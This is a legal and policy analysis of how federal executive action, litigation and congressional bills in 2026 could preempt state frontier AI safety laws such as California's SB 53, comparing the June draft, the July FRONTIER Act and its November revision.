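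The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) has the task closest to frontier safety. It must consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. If valid, such a standard could displace much of SB 53. However, the order cites no statute giving the FCC authority over AI models, and the commission mainly regulates communications by wire, radio, satellite and cable. The FCC's deadline falls 90 days after Commerce publishes its list, so Commerce's delay has held up the FCC as well.

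The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs. The argument for preemption is that if a state law makes a developer adjust an accurate answer to avoid a discriminatory result, users get something less accurate than they expect, which the FTC could treat as deception. The developer could not then obey both laws, so the federal ban would override the state law.

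The commission published a proposed policy statement on July 1, 2026, sixteen weeks late. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) cited Colorado's law as an example of one that is "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The commission would also pursue companies that steer their models toward undisclosed aims, including ideological ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026). The comment period closed on July 31. The digital rights group EFF (2026) urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal, arguing that the commission cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced and that policing the accuracy of AI outputs would violate the First Amendment.

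Even a final policy statement would not bind courts. It would announce how the FTC reads its statute, but a judge would still have to decide whether the state law conflicts with that statute. The theory also fits frontier safety laws badly. SB 53 does not dictate a model's answers. A developer might promise in its safety framework that its model will refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent, but the developer chooses that safeguard itself, and a refusal is not a false answer.

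### The interstate commerce claim

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not unduly interfere with that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. The doctrine appeals to opponents of state AI laws because it needs no new statute. They argue that if training a model is a national activity, California is regulating the whole country when it sets rules for training.

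The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore most of the cost. The producers conceded that the law treated Californian and out-of-state farmers alike, but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming in other states. The Court rejected any general rule against state laws with such effects, and even the dissenters agreed.

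The frontier safety laws look at least as secure in this respect. A company that sells a chatbot to Californians is in much the same position as a farmer who sells them pork. The laws also don't favor local companies, and many of the developers that SB 53 covers are Californian.

Challengers still have two arguments. First, *Ross* did not overturn an older case against states directly regulating transactions that have no connection to them. A developer could argue that SB 53 does something similar by requiring a risk assessment of a model that the company trains in Tennessee and uses only internally. Second, a developer could invoke a balancing test, under which a law fails if its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. The justices split badly on how to apply this test to the pork law, and four of them would have let the claim go forward. But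 SB 53 mostly requires wealthy companies to publish documents and report incidents, which is a lighter burden than making farmers rebuild barns, as the pork law did. The emergency shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November 2026 would be much harder to defend.

### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

xAI sued Weiser on April 9, 2026, to block Colorado's AI Act, SB 24-205. The act concerned algorithmic discrimination, such as an AI system that unfairly rejects job or loan applicants of one race. It did not regulate catastrophic risk. The Justice Department joined the case about two weeks later. Although the executive order puts interstate commerce first among its legal theories, the department's complaint relied on equal protection, alleging that the act compelled and authorized discrimination based on race, sex and religion, as Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging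 Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* explains. xAI itself did raise the interstate commerce claim, among others.

Accounts differ on whether a court then blocked the act. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Chung (2026), in *Minute Order*, granted a joint request to pause the case and temporarily stay enforcement, but the court did not rule on whether the act was constitutional. Weiser may not open an investigation or bring a case over any violation that occurs up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI does not have to file that request until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final rules.

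Weiser had his own reasons to agree. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes him as already skeptical of the act, and the legislature was about to rewrite it. The stay also covers the replacement, SB 26-189, which removes many of the provisions xAI had challenged. EPIC thinks the new law may make some or all of the claims moot.

Colorado's rules were still in draft on October 26, when Crenshaw (2026) set out the US Chamber of Commerce's objections in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*. The replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027. If Colorado adopts final rules on December 15, xAI files its request on January 12, and the court rules on March 1, Weiser's successor could act only on violations after March 15. Earlier violations would go unpunished even if xAI lost. The suit has therefore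 delayed enforcement for everyone the law covers, although no judge has found anything wrong with the law.

Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, is defending his state's ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of real people, which carries penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on July 27, 2026, five days before the ban took effect. On August 18, the Justice Department filed a statement that took no position on xAI's request for an injunction but argued that the law goes further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, the court refused to block the law, mainly because of xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the decision doesn't settle whether the law violates the First Amendment. xAI has appealed.

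Neither case concerns a frontier AI safety law. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* reports that the Colorado intervention was the administration's first move in court against state AI regulation, so the federal government had not sued over SB 53 in the law's first four months. It has probably not sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or AISMA since then, because a suit would have been major news.

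A future suit would probably have a better chance with a First Amendment argument than with one based on interstate commerce. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate hate speech and disinformation, because they likely compelled the companies to speak on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that making it publish its views on catastrophic risk also compels such speech. California could answer that a safety framework mostly describes a company's own testing and security, which is closer to an ordinary product disclosure. xAI has separately challenged AB 2013, California's law on documenting training data, and that case may show how courts treat disclosure duties for AI developers.

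### Pressure without a court

The White House got a quicker result in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, had proposed a bill to require frontier developers to publish safety plans and to protect whistleblowers. In February 2026 the White House sent the legislature's Republicans a letter opposing the bill outright and calling it impossible to fix. The bill died when the session ended in March. The letter may not have been the only cause, but the White House could send it without a legal theory, a judge or a finished list from the Commerce Department. Axios described the administration's calls to state legislators as an "ad-hoc, whack-a-mole approach" in place of an actual federal policy.

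This kind of pressure depends on legislators wanting to stay on good terms with the president. It has not stopped state legislation overall. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) says that 29 states had enacted AI laws by the middle of 2026, though federal efforts may have limited the number. The pressure also did not stop the Democratic governors of the two states that followed California. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days after the executive order, and Illinois's governor signed AISMA the following July.

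## Bills that would replace state enforcement with federal oversight

The first federal plan to follow the executive order was a set of legislative recommendations that the White House published on March 20, 2026. The framework called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It would bar states from regulating AI development, which the White House considers "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. States also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalize developers when others use their models to break the law, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

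State attorneys general could still enforce generally applicable child protection laws, including those against AI-generated sexual abuse material. SB 53 would almost certainly be preempted because it regulates how companies develop models. The limit on penalizing developers might also apply beyond frontier AI safety laws. If a chatbot helped someone plan an attack and an attorney general sued the company under ordinary consumer law, the company could argue that the state was punishing it for another person's crime.

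### The June draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Bullock, Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium and spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted her to support the bill. The draft combines the federal duties for frontier developers that she wanted with the three-year bar he wanted on state laws "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model.

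The federal duties copied much of SB 53, including safety frameworks and incident reports within 15 days. CAISI would have run the system. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, each violation would have carried a penalty of up to $1 million, with every day counting as a separate violation, and both federal and state attorneys general could have sought injunctions. State attorneys general could therefore have enforced the federal frontier law instead of their own states' laws.

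The number of other state laws preempted would have depended on the meaning of "specifically regulating". No existing preemption statute uses that phrase, so courts have no direct precedent for interpreting it. Bullock places its breadth between that of two familiar phrases. "Relating to" is broader and can displace any state law with a connection to the federal subject. "Expressly regulates", from the federal spam law, is narrower and displaces only laws that regulate the subject on their face.

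Bullock expects courts to look at what a state law does in practice. He relies on *National Meat Association v. Harris*, a Supreme Court case about a federal statute that stopped states from regulating slaughterhouse operations. California had banned the sale of certain pork, and the Court held that the ban was preempted because it in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated. By the same reasoning, a state chatbot law could be preempted if companies could comply only by retraining their models, even if the law's text mentioned only deployment.

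The draft also defined development broadly, to include training and fine-tuning a model and deciding before release whether it met safety thresholds. Bullock thinks the bar would almost certainly have covered the three frontier laws, Texas's ban on developing AI intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and Colorado's new law on automated decisions. He is unsure about child safety laws for chatbots, such as Idaho's. He worries most about losing the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks become harder to deny.

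The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Bullock also opposed the draft as written but thought its federal half was the best framework yet proposed.

### The July bill

Seven weeks later, three Republicans and three Democrats, including Obernolte and Trahan, introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026). Section 9(b) would indefinitely bar states from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations" on AI developers on catastrophic-risk transparency, third-party audits or incident reporting.

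The bill's savings clauses preserve generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, laws protecting minors from harmful uses of AI, and rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. States could also regulate the businesses and people who use AI systems, as long as they don't impose substantive obligations on developers related to training, testing or release.

California could dispute the word "new" in the clause, arguing that SB 53 isn't new because it came before the federal act, or that a duty already in federal law adds nothing new. But the clause forbids enforcement as well as adoption, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and AISMA as targets. The summary would not bind a court, but it leaves little doubt that the sponsors wanted the clause to cover those laws.

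Many of the federal duties are stricter than California's. Developers would have to report incidents within 72 hours, including stolen model weights or loss of control even if nobody was hurt. Large developers would need an outside audit every year. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed organization to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. California's SB 53 has a broader honesty rule, which covers misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them. The bill penalizes developers' false statements only in particular documents, such as the report published with a model, the registration filed with Commerce and the largest developers' responses to their safety assessments.

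A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules and receive the reports. Any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and to sue under the federal law. The state could seek an injunction and up to $1 million per violation per day. It would have to notify the US attorney general, normally before filing. The US attorney general could then join the case or bring a separate one that would pause the state's.

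The opt-in would let attorneys general in every state sue, not just those in the three states with frontier safety laws. Anyone who supports preemption because they worry that elected officials might pursue out-of-state companies for publicity should dislike this part of the bill.

The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $10 million a day for disobeying. State attorneys general would have no part in enforcing those orders.

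### The November revision

On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that turns Section 9(b) into "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. She had not released the full text by November 29, when Broadband Breakfast described the change. Obernolte is still talking to her but has not formally joined the new version, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer.

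| | June draft | July bill | November revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal body in charge | CAISI | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | New regulator in the Commerce Department |
| Maximum penalty for breaking the main duties | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day | Text not yet public |
| State attorneys general | Can sue under federal law | Can sue under federal law after opting in | Text not yet public |
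| SB 53's enforcement clause | Unusable for three years, at least for duties about development | Largely unusable, with no end date | Survives where SB 53 is more protective |

### One broken promise under each version

The developer in the earlier example, whose safety framework promises a biological-weapons test before every release, might release a model on June 1 but not run the test until July 1. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million if a court counted this as one violation.

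Under the June draft, California's attorney general could not have sued under SB 53, because testing before release is part of development. A federal suit would have been possible if the draft's duty to publish a framework also required developers to follow it, as SB 53's does.

The July bill settles that point by requiring large developers to "comply with" their frameworks, so any attorney general who had opted in could sue. The maximum penalty for thirty days of violation would be $30 million, and a court could order the company to run the test. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violation, the state's suit would stop, and it would resume only if the federal case was dismissed without a binding decision on the merits. A lenient federal settlement might therefore end the state's case as well.

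California's attorney general could argue that section 9(b) doesn't bar the state's suit, because the section covers the disclosure of safety practices, while SB 53's duty to follow a safety framework concerns conduct. The company would answer that the bar covers any obligation "with respect to" disclosure, and that the duty to follow a framework makes no sense without the duty to publish one. The company's argument seems somewhat stronger. SB 53's whistleblower protections would have a better chance of surviving, since they don't fit any of the three areas.

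Under the November revision, the attorney general would first have to show that SB 53 was more protective. That could be hard if Trahan keeps the July duties and penalties, because the federal law would contain the same duty to follow a framework and a much higher maximum penalty. If SB 53 did survive, its main value would be independent enforcement, because the US attorney general could not pause a case under state law simply by filing a federal one.

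### Gaps in time and rules that cannot change

The July bill's preemption clause would take effect on enactment, but many of the federal duties would start later. If the bill became law on March 1, 2027, California would immediately lose most of its power to enforce SB 53. The federal duty to publish and follow a safety framework would not begin until March 1, 2028, and Commerce would have until August 28, 2027, to set up the system for receiving incident reports. For up to a year, an attorney general with evidence of a broken safety promise might be able to use only general consumer law.

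The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which otherwise praised the bill, asked Congress to keep the state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. Its statement appears in *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from Lori Trahan's office. A clause delaying preemption until the federal duties begin would easily close the gap between the two regimes, and a uniform standard doesn't require that gap.

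State law could also disappear without a lasting replacement. A developer might persuade a court that the federal disclosure duties violate the First Amendment, much as social media companies did with a California law. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, warns that the bar on state laws could outlive those duties because nothing in the bill ties preemption to them. Adding a sentence that makes preemption depend on the duties would fix this too.

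The objection about freezing the rules of 2026 is harder to answer. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the June draft took the existing floor and turned it "into a federal ceiling", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock similarly worries that a modest federal law might stay in place for years after it had become inadequate, because states have passed frontier laws far more easily than Congress has.

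Supporters can reply that the July bill lets the rules change over time, since the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and review them every year. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation argues that independent verifiers can adapt to the technology in a way that fixed rules cannot. But the Under Secretary could raise, not lower, the computing and spending thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act again. The June draft's three-year limit at least gave Congress a deadline, but the July bill dropped it.

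Section 9(b) may also displace the lightest state rules while leaving a much heavier one in place. In November, Newsom proposed giving California the power to shut down models in an emergency. That power might survive the clause because it is not a disclosure rule, an audit or a reporting duty, although a developer could still argue that it conflicts with the federal system for emergency orders.

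### Which law is more protective

A floor avoids most of these problems, but someone has to decide which law is more protective. A 24-hour reporting deadline is plainly more protective than a 72-hour one. Other comparisons are less obvious. SB 53 counts a company as large if its annual revenue is over $500 million, while the July bill also requires $1 billion in AI spending over three years. A company with high revenue and modest AI spending would be large only under SB 53, but the July bill is stricter for the companies it covers. Whether SB 53 is "more protective" depends on whether a court compares whole laws or single provisions.

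If Congress lets judges decide which state laws qualify, developers could contest each law for years. If it lets the Commerce Department decide, an administration opposed to state regulation could find that few qualify. Comparing the laws provision by provision would probably work best, because a judge could uphold California's rule on misleading statements without deciding whether SB 53 is better overall.

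The industry objects that a federal floor would allow the patchwork of state laws to continue. A company would have to follow the federal law and any stricter rules each state added. The cost would depend on whether those rules set deadlines or restrict models.

### Anthropic's draft and the attorneys general

Anthropic has asked Congress for preemption limited to frontier safety. Politico published a leaked draft of Anthropic's bill on October 16, 2026. The draft would displace SB 53, the RAISE Act and AISMA but spare child safety and other state laws, according to Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026). In return, developers would have to test their most powerful models, publish their findings, submit to independent evaluation and maintain strong security, a company spokesperson said in New Vision's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*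 (2026).

Unlike the July bill, the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode argues that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model. An attorney general could lose a remedy available under general law as well as the fines in the frontier laws. The federal replacement would also be weaker, because evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

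In September 2026, 26 state attorneys general asked Congress for a federal framework. That request does not imply support for preemption, because a federal framework can leave stricter state laws in place. The July bill and Trahan's revision are both federal frameworks, but only the revision would do so.

### The position in December 2026

By December 4, Congress had three serious frontier bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". One of the bills is Trahan's revision. Another, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require federal approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft and the only one of the three with a Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, but stronger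 state laws could fill some of the gap.

Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, which makes a federal ceiling less likely to pass there. Any bill not passed by then must be reintroduced in the new Congress. The White House relies mainly on voluntary commitments and has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. State attorneys general cannot enforce that deadline, but they might sue a company for deception if it falsely claimed to have met it.

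Among those who have sought preemption, Trahan has most clearly come around to a federal floor. The White House framework is incompatible with a floor because it would bar states from regulating AI development at all. Ball's draft statute would block new state disclosure duties for three years, and Anthropic's leaked draft would override state frontier AI laws even where they are stricter. Obernolte has not committed to a position, and apparently neither has the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that estimates preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that figure is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and it depends on the group's own assumptions about state AI laws in general. The estimate therefore gives little reason to reject a floor for the few companies that build frontier models.
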